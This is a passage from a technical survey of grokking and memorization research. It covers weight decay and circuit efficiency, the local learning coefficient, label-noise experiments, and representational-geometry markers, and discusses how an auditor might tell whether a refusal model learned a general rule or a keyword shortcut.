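Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why training moves to the generalizing circuit when the training answers are already correct. With weight decay, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Even when every answer is correct, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ keeps falling if the network becomes more confident. More confidence usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches a given confidence with smaller weights. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

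Grokking also requires the model to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues found that test loss never fell when the generalizing circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that a circuit's efficiency, meaning how small its weights can be for a given confidence, depends on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store something for nearly every added example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. A generalizing circuit already gets the added examples right. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient than generalizing only below some critical dataset size. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only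 be memorized, and others on enough real data that the trigonometric circuit produced over 95 percent of the output. For a given confidence, the random-label networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

The account predicted, before anyone had tested it, that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and observed it when they trained networks on the full dataset and then continued on small parts of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to near zero. The threshold was sharp and, as predicted, did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The smaller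 datasets contained no new or conflicting examples. If something similar happened in a safety-trained model, further training on a small part of its original data could undo its generalization without lowering its training score.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. This outcome, called semi-grokking, was a weaker prediction because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate completely. Among 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least 6 clearly ended with partial generalization, including one with 83 percent test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that some of the 6 would also have generalized fully with more training.

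Their account relies on weight decay, but grokking can happen without it. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved this in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* for a model with one informative input and many random ones. The informative input always determines the label, but its size $\varepsilon$ is small, so the model learns to use it slowly. Meanwhile, the weights on the random inputs quickly fit much of the training data.

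Gning and Dohmatob also showed that too much weight decay can prevent grokking. In one experiment with 400 examples, 360 random inputs and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the model reached 95 percent test accuracy without weight decay but never did with a weight decay of 0.001. Their theory puts the cutoff at about 0.00017. An informative input this small needs large weights to have any effect, and weight decay suppresses them.

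Weight decay thus favors the circuit that needs the smallest weights, which is not always the one that generalizes best. In the refusal example, the keyword rule would already handle any added harmful requests that contain the same keywords, so its efficiency should not fall as the dataset grows. If spotting a few words takes smaller weights than recognizing harm, weight decay would keep favoring the keyword rule no matter how many such requests developers added.

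### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how degenerate a solution is, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, for small $\varepsilon$

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

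Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, these settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. The second weight then has no effect on the loss, which makes the solution more degenerate, or simpler, and lowers the coefficient $\lambda$.

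Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher $\lambda$ to a generalizing one with a lower $\lambda$. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models with redundant weights, ranks solutions by approximately

$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the training loss. Lower is better, so when two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ is more probable. The theory doesn't predict when ordinary training will move from one to the other.

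Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points. On average, $\lambda$ peaked and then fell as validation accuracy shot up, while training accuracy hardly changed. They estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone and didn't need to know the algorithm. A standard measure of loss curvature followed $\lambda$ through the grokking transition but then began to rise again while $\lambda$ kept falling. An auditor relying on curvature could have mistaken this later rise for a return to memorizing.

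The evidence for the ordering comes from these measured curves, not from the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived. For their network, with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give the opposite order, with at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a generic late-stage solution. But the memorizing formula treats the hidden layer as frozen, and Cullen and colleagues say that trained networks may fall below the late-stage value.

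An absolute threshold on $\lambda$ would not work either. Among networks that all generalized, the final $\lambda$ grew in proportion to their width. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions a comparison on a different task in which a wide memorizing network had a lower $\lambda$ than a small model that generalized. Lakkapragada also trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. A quantity combining loss and $\lambda$ was only weakly related to how long grokking took, though the relationship was in the expected direction. The coefficient seems more useful for following one network through training than for comparing different networks.

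### Model size

Networks do not always memorize first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured a generalization time and a memorization time for each size. Generalization time was the number of passes through the data before the model reached 99 percent accuracy on held-out examples. Memorization time was the number of passes the model needed to fit random labels containing as much information as the real training set.

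They estimated that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorization time depended mostly on $f$, the fraction of this capacity that the dataset would fill, and was roughly $12\,e^{11.1f}$ passes. That is about 15 passes when the dataset would fill 2 percent of the capacity, and about 3,100 when it would fill half.

The smallest models learned neither the training set nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Still larger ones memorized first and generalized later. Across ten primes, the model size at which memorizing becomes faster than generalizing predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent below the predicted one, and the gap varied with the training settings.

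A model's capacity to memorize is therefore poor evidence that it memorized. The outcome in these experiments depended on which solution the model learned faster, and larger models had a growing advantage at memorizing. Song and Ye's formulas predicted that no model size would grok consistently with primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

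### Language models

Unlike these networks, language models see most of their pretraining text only about once, so they have little chance to memorize it through repetition. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized from the step at which its loss became low and stayed low. In mathematics, code, commonsense questions and scientific questions, benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many texts in this sense. The delay differed by subject, and the model had to memorize far more before it improved at mathematics and code.

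This is weaker evidence of a switch than a modular-addition run provides. A model can have a low loss on a text because it predicts that kind of text well, and Li and colleagues note that the loss can settle before the model has seen the text. They also sorted benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, then matched groups of these questions with groups of training texts. This sorting makes a sudden jump in accuracy more likely to appear.

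Li and colleagues based their internal measures on how OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, routes text. Each of its layers contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A text's pathway is the sequence of experts that handle it. Li and colleagues measured pathway distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. They also measured pathway consistency, how similar the chosen experts are from one layer to the next.

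Early in training, nearly all texts took the same pathway. Pathways then diverged as the model memorized individual texts, and converged again even though the training loss had leveled off. They converged most in the early layers and grew further apart in the final layer. Neither pathway distance nor consistency needs a test set, but both correlated with benchmark accuracy once accuracy in a subject had begun to rise (−0.93 to −0.98 for distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency).

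The correlations are high, but they come from one training run and at most ten checkpoints. Almost any quantity that changed steadily during this period would correlate strongly with accuracy. On the scientific questions, even a moving average of training loss had a correlation of 0.87, with higher loss going with better answers, the opposite of what one would expect. A useful marker must also separate models that score equally on familiar data, and a single run can't show whether pathways do this. So far, the measures apply only to mixture-of-experts models.

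Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott found the opposite order in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (September 2026). They trained very small transformers on artificial languages, without weight decay. In one language, any of 50 "M" words could precede any of 50 "N" words, and any of 50 "P" words could precede any of 50 "Q" words. The researchers held out some of the pairs. They then drew a line from the average embedding (the vector a model uses for a word) of the M words to that of the P words, and fed the model points along it. These points don't correspond to real words, so the model cannot have stored answers for them.

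Within a few hundred steps, points near the M end led the model to predict N words, points near the P end led it to predict Q words, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. In the largest model, this structure was weakening by step 76,000 and later disappeared. By then, even the center of the M words no longer led the model to predict N words. But the model still gave N words a high probability after real M words in held-out pairs, though lower than before. The internal measurement showed a larger loss of generalization than the held-out pairs did.

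In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the drift in bits. They built a language in which a model that had learned the grammar perfectly but stored no sentences would need 20.93 bits to encode each sentence. A model that needs fewer bits for its training sentences must have stored something about them. At first, the number of bits needed approached 20.93 for both training and held-out sentences. It stayed near that level in the smallest model. In the largest, it fell well below 20.93 for training sentences and rose well above it for held-out ones, so the model had come to rely on particular sentences at the expense of the grammar.

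These results are compatible with grokking if the order depends on which solution a network learns faster. The grammar was easy to learn because each word appeared in many combinations, and training used no weight decay to discourage memorizing later. The largest model in the first experiment also went through its training data about 4,000 times, far more than a language model does in pretraining. A network can evidently switch from memorizing to generalizing or back, so evidence of generalization at one checkpoint may not hold after more training.

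### Specific and general measures

Restricted and excluded loss are of limited use for auditing because Nanda and colleagues could compute them only after reverse-engineering the finished network. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual way to obtain a progress measure. An auditor of the refusal model would not already know the circuit for recognizing harm. Nanda and colleagues say that the reverse-engineering took a lot of manual effort and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. The measures also could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

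The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, and the pathway measures avoid this problem because they do not require knowing the algorithm, but they are less specific. A fall in $\lambda$ indicates a simpler solution, and a fall in pathway distance indicates that different inputs share more of the computation. Both could happen if a model switched from storing 1,000 requests to checking for a few keywords. These measures might detect that the model had stopped relying on individual requests, but they would not identify the rule it had adopted.

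Modular addition can't test whether a rule that gets every held-out example right would fail on other inputs, because the training and held-out pairs together include every possible input. With harmful requests, this failure remains possible because no held-out set can contain them all.

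## Label-noise experiments in which one network does both

In a grokking experiment, the memorized solution and the general one give the same answer to every training example, so researchers can only tell indirectly which one the network is using. Label noise makes the answers differ. Researchers give a known share of the training examples random wrong labels and train the network until it fits them. Suppose the task is addition modulo 97 and the training set labels 60 + 50 as 71. A network that has stored this example outputs 71, while one that applies the rule outputs 13. Researchers can look for each answer inside the network, then remove components and see which answer it still outputs.

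### Modular addition with wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of all the pairs modulo 97. In their main runs, they replaced 35 percent of the training answers with random ones. Across many runs with different amounts of data, noise and regularization, they found four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Typical conditions | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Output for wrongly labeled pairs |
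|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | No regularization | Near 100% | Near 100% | The wrong label |
| Partial inversion | Moderate weight decay | Between the other two | Near 100% | Sometimes the wrong label, sometimes the true answer |
| Full inversion | Strong weight decay | About 65% with 35% noise | Near 100% | The true answer |
| Memorization | Too little data or too much noise | Near 100% | Chance | The wrong label |

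"Inversion" means test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. In full inversion, the network gives 13 as the answer to 60 + 50 even though training penalized that answer every time. With even stronger weight decay, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero.

To tell memorizing neurons from generalizing ones, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that a general solution to modular addition has periodic weights, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. They wrote each neuron's weights as a sum of waves with sizes $c_f$ and computed the inverse participation ratio:

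$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_f |c_f|^4}{\left(\sum_f |c_f|^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if a single component carries all the weight and 1/97 if all 97 components carry equal amounts. In the coexistence networks, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

Doshi and colleagues then pruned neurons one at a time. When they started with the neurons with the lowest ratios, the network gradually stopped giving the wrong labels but stayed accurate on test pairs and correctly labeled training pairs. When they started with the neurons with the highest ratios, the network kept giving the wrong labels and lost accuracy on both other groups.

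A network that stored its mislabeled training pairs may also have stored the correctly labeled ones. In Doshi and colleagues' network, the loss of accuracy on correctly labeled training pairs shows that they depended on the same periodic neurons as the test pairs, so the network had mostly not stored them separately.

Regularization methods suppressed memorization in different ways. Weight decay and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) left few memorizing neurons. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left them in place but gave them small weights, so counting them would have overstated their effect on the output. In small transformers and three-layer networks, only weight decay reliably produced full inversion.

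In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80 percent of the labels wrong. At 80 percent, the networks did badly on test pairs. For each hidden neuron, Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in its input and output weights. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. The discarded part of the weights, run as a separate network, mainly reproduced the wrong labels.

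The trained networks had already learned the rule before the filter was applied, but the memorized part masked it in the output. The researchers knew that the solution was periodic, so the filter could in principle have created the rule, but periodic weights are not enough to add numbers. The phases of the two input waves also have to add up to the phase of the output wave. They did so approximately in the trained networks, and the filter doesn't adjust phases.

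Pruning whole neurons recovered much less of the rule, even when Liu and Lu ranked neurons by the same periodicity ratio. Most of the improvement came from separating frequencies within each neuron, so many neurons must have carried parts of both solutions. Doshi and colleagues may have found a cleaner split because they used less label noise or a different activation function (the nonlinear step in each neuron). A search for separate memorizing neurons can fail even in a network that contains a general rule. Liu and Lu's filter, like restricted and excluded loss, works only if researchers already know the form of the general solution.

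### A correct answer that later layers replace

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines what a language model does when it gives a memorized wrong answer. The model might skip the general computation and retrieve the stored label (switching), or it might compute the general answer and then replace it with the stored label (overriding).

Du and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had answers with every digit wrong. The finished model reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and also got nearly all new sums right. They examined the first digit of the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Unlike a trained probe, the lens has no parameters of its own to fit, so it can't memorize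 which answers go with which inputs.

On the wrongly labeled sums, the lens gave the true first digit about 50 percent of the time at layer 2 and the memorized digit about 10 percent of the time. At layer 3, it almost never gave the true digit and almost always gave the memorized one. This supports the idea that the model computes the true answer and then overrides it with the memorized one. But the lens gave the true digit in only about half of the cases, so it does not show that the model computed the right answer to every sum it had memorized.

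The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, the model has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew (the bridge entity), and then Drew's crush, Helen. If a training example gives the wrong person, the model could in principle store that name with the question without identifying the mentor. On wrongly labeled questions, a linear probe at layer 5 still recovered the true answer more than 30 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

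Du and colleagues then tested whether the memorized answers depended on the bridge entity. They deleted the directions that probes used to read it, until new probes were less than 10 percent accurate. This made the model less likely to give its memorized wrong answers, but the effect was smaller than on new questions. It was strongest when they deleted the directions at layer 2. The model was therefore using part of the general computation to retrieve a label that contradicted that computation's result. For this reason, Du and colleagues describe memorization as building on the reasoning mechanism, even though the model ends up outputting the memorized label instead of the correct answer.

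In the addition model, the researchers traced the replacement to small changes in individual neurons. Before the model memorized the wrong labels, one neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training set gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. After memorization, the neuron's activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its behavior on other problems stayed much the same. When the researchers put activations from the earlier checkpoint back into the higher layers, the model largely lost its memorized answers and got new sums right.

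In both of these tasks, the model first learned the rule, applied it even to the wrongly labeled examples, and only later memorized their labels. But Liu and Lu found that at the very start of training, their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, as did a small image network. They used full-batch training, where every update uses the whole training set, and suggest that this can give wrongly labeled examples more influence on each update. An early checkpoint may therefore already contain some memorization.

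### True labels in networks that output wrong ones

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the true classes of images in networks that had memorized wrong ones. For each class $k$, they collected a layer's activations for all training images with that label, right or wrong, and found a subspace that contained most of their variation. To classify a new image with activation $h$, their probe picks the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it:

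$$\cos\theta_k=\frac{\|P_k h\|}{\|h\|}$$

Here $P_k$ projects an activation onto the subspace for class $k$. The probe uses only the labels the network was trained on, including the wrong ones.

One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 80 percent of the labels redrawn at random. The trained network classified only about a third of the test images correctly, but a probe on its later layers classified more than 80 percent correctly. On photographs in 100 classes, the probe's accuracy was 45 percent higher than the network's in relative terms, but this was only an increase from about 3.4 to 5 percent.

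This is partly because the labels still contain information about the true classes. After this relabeling, about 28 percent of the images labeled "3" are really threes, and each other digit makes up about 8 percent. The network has to fit every image separately, but the probe summarizes thousands of images per class, so the real threes influence its summary of "3" more than any other digit does. A probe could benefit from this even if the network had learned nothing.

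Ketha and Ramaswamy checked for this by applying the probe to networks with random, untrained weights. Except at low noise levels, the probe did better on these untrained networks than the trained networks' own outputs did. It usually did better again on at least one layer of a trained network, but not on the MNIST network with 80 percent noise. The result of more than 80 percent on that network is therefore not evidence that training had improved its representation of digits.

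The evidence was stronger when the researchers built the probe from the true labels. In every model they tested, the probe did better on at least one layer after the model had trained on corrupted labels than before. On an MNIST network trained with completely random labels, the probe reached 95 percent test accuracy, while the network's output was no better than guessing.

An auditor who found that a representation separated the digits this well could not conclude that the network classified them well. That conclusion would be false here and for Liu and Lu's networks with 80 percent noise. Ketha and Ramaswamy warn against using their probe to predict how a model will perform when deployed. A probe therefore needs to be paired with a causal test, such as Doshi and colleagues' pruning or Du and colleagues' deletion of the bridge entity. Even then, an ablation on familiar inputs can mislead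 the auditor about behavior on unfamiliar ones.

### Switching between a stored answer and a sum

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, ran a causal test in larger models. They trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, to add four numbers. For ten pairs of numbers, they trained the models to output a fixed code instead of the sum whenever the pair appeared as the third and fourth numbers. One such pair was 91 and 497, so the training answer to 21 + 285 + 91 + 497 was a code, not 894.

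They stopped training while the models still sometimes gave the code and sometimes the sum. This let them find pairs of inputs that differed only in the order of the first two numbers, where the model gave the code for one and the sum for the other. They compared each neuron's average activation in the two cases. The differences were small in early layers and larger in deeper ones.

Huang and colleagues then shifted the neurons most strongly associated with either response. In GPT-2, this changed the output from the code to the correct sum in 70.3 percent of cases and from the sum to the code in 67.6 percent. In LLaMA, the rates were 92.3 and 66.7 percent. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed, shifting the same neurons also worked, at rates of 77.1 and 57.4 percent.

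As a control, they shifted randomly chosen neurons by random amounts, and the model never produced either the desired response or its original one. The random shifts evidently disrupted the model, so they don't show what a gentler shift to unrelated neurons would have done. Shifting the selected neurons worked in both directions and with a new seed, which is better evidence that those neurons affect which response the model gives.

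The neurons did not work as well on other tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained the models on short passages that implied a person's color, with each name associated with particular colors during training. Neurons chosen on this task changed a code into a sum in only 15.4 percent of cases and a sum into a code in 9.3 percent. An auditor therefore could not reliably use neurons found on one task to switch a model between memorizing and generalizing on another.

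### Where memorization happens

In an early layer-by-layer comparison, *DNN or k-NN* (2018), Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro concluded that image networks trained on random labels memorized them only in the last layers. They gave each layer of a trained network a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The classifier's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer in networks trained on true labels, but in networks trained on random labels it could recover the training labels only in the last layers.

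Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, found a similar pattern in networks that learned both correct and wrong labels. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent of the labels wrong, then compared the average activations for correctly and wrongly labeled images of the same class, such as frogs labeled "frog" and frogs labeled as something else. The two averages moved apart during training, most of all near the output. In the seven-layer network, correctly classified test images stayed close to the correctly labeled training images, which may be how the network fitted the wrong labels without applying them to new images.

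*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* found instead that memorization often depends on a small set of neurons scattered across layers, not on the last layer or any few layers. The researchers also showed that training can confine memorization to chosen neurons, by keeping most neurons always active and switching on a small additional set only for particular examples. Switching off that set after training cut accuracy on mislabeled images from 100 to 0.1 percent on MNIST and from 99 to 3 percent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labeled images fell only slightly, and the ones the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous.

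These findings are compatible because the methods measure different things. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and the logit lens show where a memorized label becomes detectable, while ablation shows which components it depends on. In Du and colleagues' second model, for example, probes started to detect memorized answers at layer 4, but deleting the bridge entity did the most damage at layer 2. An auditor who examined only the last few layers could detect that the model had memorized something but miss much of how it did so.

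### Random wrong labels are not narrow rules

Label noise is useful because the stored answer and the general answer conflict on known training inputs. A narrow rule, such as the keyword rule, doesn't create this conflict because it gives the right answer to every training request.

Suppose developers had wrongly labeled 20 of the harmful requests as ones to answer, and an auditor found that the model computed a refusal for them in its middle layers and replaced it in later layers. This would show that the model had learned some rule that applied to those 20 requests. If they contained the usual keywords, the rule could be to refuse harmful requests or to refuse requests with those keywords.

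The two kinds of memorization can shift the same internal measurement in opposite directions. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, measured how much each neuron's activation varied across examples (its entropy) and how much information pairs of neurons shared (their mutual information). Networks trained with more randomly shuffled labels had higher entropy and lower mutual information. In another experiment, they colored MNIST digits so that color predicted the label in training, and networks that relied more on color had lower entropy and higher mutual information. An auditor who had learned from label-noise experiments to treat high entropy as a warning sign would have judged the networks that relied on color to be the safest.

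Bansal and colleagues needed only unlabeled examples like the training data. On the colored digits, each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their accuracy when color no longer predicted the label. Agreement was much weaker for gender bias in models that predict occupations from biographies, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.60. The measures are also only comparative, so an auditor needs either a similar model known to generalize well or advance knowledge of which kind of memorization to expect.

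Huang and colleagues' codes are closer to a narrow rule than random labels are. Their models gave the code for new sums whenever one of the ten pairs came third and fourth, much as the keyword model refuses new requests that contain "bomb". But the researchers had planted the pairs themselves, and they found the relevant neurons by comparing inputs where the model gave the code with inputs where it gave the sum. To make the same comparison for the keyword rule, an auditor would already need requests on which the rule fails.

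## Comparisons across many models using the geometry of their representations

An auditor needs a marker that separates models with equal scores on familiar data. To test a candidate marker, researchers can train many networks on one task with different settings, keeping their scores on familiar data close together. They then compute the marker from each network's activations on familiar data and check how well it predicts performance on unfamiliar data. They do not have to plant wrong labels or know what algorithm a network has learned.

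In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared the representational geometry of image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used several standard architectures and two training algorithms. For each combination of architecture and algorithm, they did 48 training runs, covering four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network had a training accuracy above 99 percent and a test accuracy between 88 and 95 percent.

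The unfamiliar data were photographs from CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) and ImageNet, showing things that CIFAR-10 does not contain. A CIFAR-10 network has no output for a class such as tulips, so Chou and colleagues froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations, using labeled pictures of the new classes. They then recorded the classifier's test accuracy, which is called transfer accuracy.

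### Measuring the shape of a class

The activation vectors for all pictures of one class, such as frogs, form a cloud of points, which this literature calls an object manifold. Chou and colleagues measured these clouds in the last layer before the output.

The simplest of their geometric measures is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions, then

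$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

A cloud with variances 4, 4, 4 and 4 has a participation ratio of $16^2/64=4$. A cloud with variances 13, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total variance, but its ratio is $16^2/172$, or about 1.5, because most of its variation is along one of its four directions. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) interprets the ratio as a number of equally active directions. Multiplying every variance by 100 would leave the ratio unchanged, so it measures a cloud's shape and not its size. Bartlett and colleagues' effective rank $R_k$ is the same formula applied to the tail variances of the inputs.

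The participation ratio counts every picture equally and ignores where the other classes are. Chou and colleagues therefore added three measures that depend on how hard the classes are to tell apart. Imagine projecting the activations onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. A low value means that the classes are easy to separate. For $P$ classes,

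$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, with more weight on the points that matter most for placing the boundary. The effective radius, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the spread of those points relative to the position of their center. The effective utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, is the share of $N_{\text{crit}}$ that comes from variation within the classes rather than from the positions of their centers.

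An example with two classes shows what low utility means. Suppose that separating the centers takes one dimension by itself, whatever happens to the spread around them:

| $D_{\text{eff}}$ | $R_{\text{eff}}$ | Dimensions due to spread within classes | $N_{\text{crit}}$ | $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 |

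Each step down the table makes the two classes easier to separate. But the last step saves only about two dimensions, even though it removes nearly all the remaining variation within the classes. Low utility is a sign that compression has continued after it stopped helping much with the original task.

### Forecasting transfer to new classes

Across the CIFAR-10 networks, lower effective dimension, utility and participation ratio were each associated with worse transfer accuracy. The pattern held for different designs, network sizes and training algorithms, and for both sets of new classes. CIFAR-10 test accuracy had only a weak and inconsistent relationship with transfer, as did simple statistics such as how many neurons were active. Other geometric measures predicted transfer well in some settings and badly in others.

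The measures worked about as well when Chou and colleagues computed them on the training images. That would help an auditor who has the 1,000 refusal requests and little else.

Chou and colleagues suggest that the compressed networks had become overspecialized, relying on a smaller set of features, and connect this with shortcut learning. Bansal and colleagues' result with colored digits is consistent with this, since the networks that relied on color had less varied activations. But Chou and colleagues did not deliberately introduce a shortcut or check which features their networks used. The networks also differed in learning rate and weight decay, which could have affected compression and transfer separately.

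### A test on public ImageNet models

The second test used networks that other people had trained. PyTorch, a popular software library, offers two sets of trained weights for many network designs, and the newer set usually has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues took 20 such pairs and measured the effective dimension and utility of both versions on ImageNet pictures. If one version was higher on both measures by more than the estimation error, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then measured transfer accuracy on nine datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

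The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Chou and colleagues write that these came from 15 models, which would make 135 comparisons with nine datasets, but their results list only 14 pairs, and 14 times 9 is 126. The success rate varied a lot between kinds of network:

| Kind of network | Pairs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| RegNet | 8 | 58 of 72 |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 12 of 27 |
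| MobileNet, ResNet and WideResNet | 3 | 22 of 27 |

For comparison, Chou and colleagues report that choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of the time. This figure matches 67 of 180 comparisons, so it appears to cover all 20 pairs. On the 126 comparisons where the geometric measures gave a prediction, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times, or 32 percent.

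ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline here, however, because always choosing the *less* accurate version would do better than chance without any geometry. On the same 126 comparisons, always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times, or 67 percent. The geometric measures were right seven more times than this rule, and all seven came from WideResNet, the one pair where they favored the newer weights. They were right about WideResNet on eight of nine datasets, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one pair.

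The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because each of the 14 pairs supplies nine of them and eight of the pairs are RegNets. Other measures, alone or two at a time, were right 62 to 76 percent of the time, so the results don't show that effective dimension and utility are the best choice. The test is good evidence that ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide to transfer, but much weaker evidence that geometry can predict which model will transfer better when there isn't a simpler clue, such as the age of the weights.

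### Corrupted images and untrained networks

Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 pictures corrupted with noise, fog or altered brightness. The classes were the same, so the networks could classify these pictures with their original outputs. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on the corrupted pictures, though not a fully reliable one, and the link between compression and poor performance did not hold for them.

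A different geometric measure may work for corrupted images. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) links each familiar image to its nearest neighbors within its class and measures the shape of the resulting graph. Across checkpoints, simpler and more smoothly connected graphs predicted better accuracy on corrupted images. An auditor would need to know that corruption was the likely problem before choosing this measure over effective dimension.

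Untrained networks are another exception. Chou and colleagues, citing *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), note that networks with random weights have a very high effective dimension and generalize badly. High dimension is therefore a sign of good generalization only among networks that have learned the task about equally well. There is no threshold above which a network can be assumed to generalize, and an auditor with a single model would have nothing to compare it with.

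### Earlier work that favored compact representations

Earlier studies had found that compact representations were better. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated how many coordinates are needed to describe a set of activations, even if the activations lie on a curved surface. They treated each activation as a point and divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbor by the distance to its nearest. If the points lie evenly on a $d$-dimensional surface, the median of this ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a plane and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimate is the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios.

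They applied this to 14 networks trained on ImageNet. In the last hidden layer, the estimated dimension ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network. Networks with lower dimension tended to have lower test error, with a correlation of 0.94. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, a small network trained on shuffled labels fitted them all, and its dimension rose towards the output instead of falling. Here an internal measurement clearly separates memorizing individual examples from generalizing.

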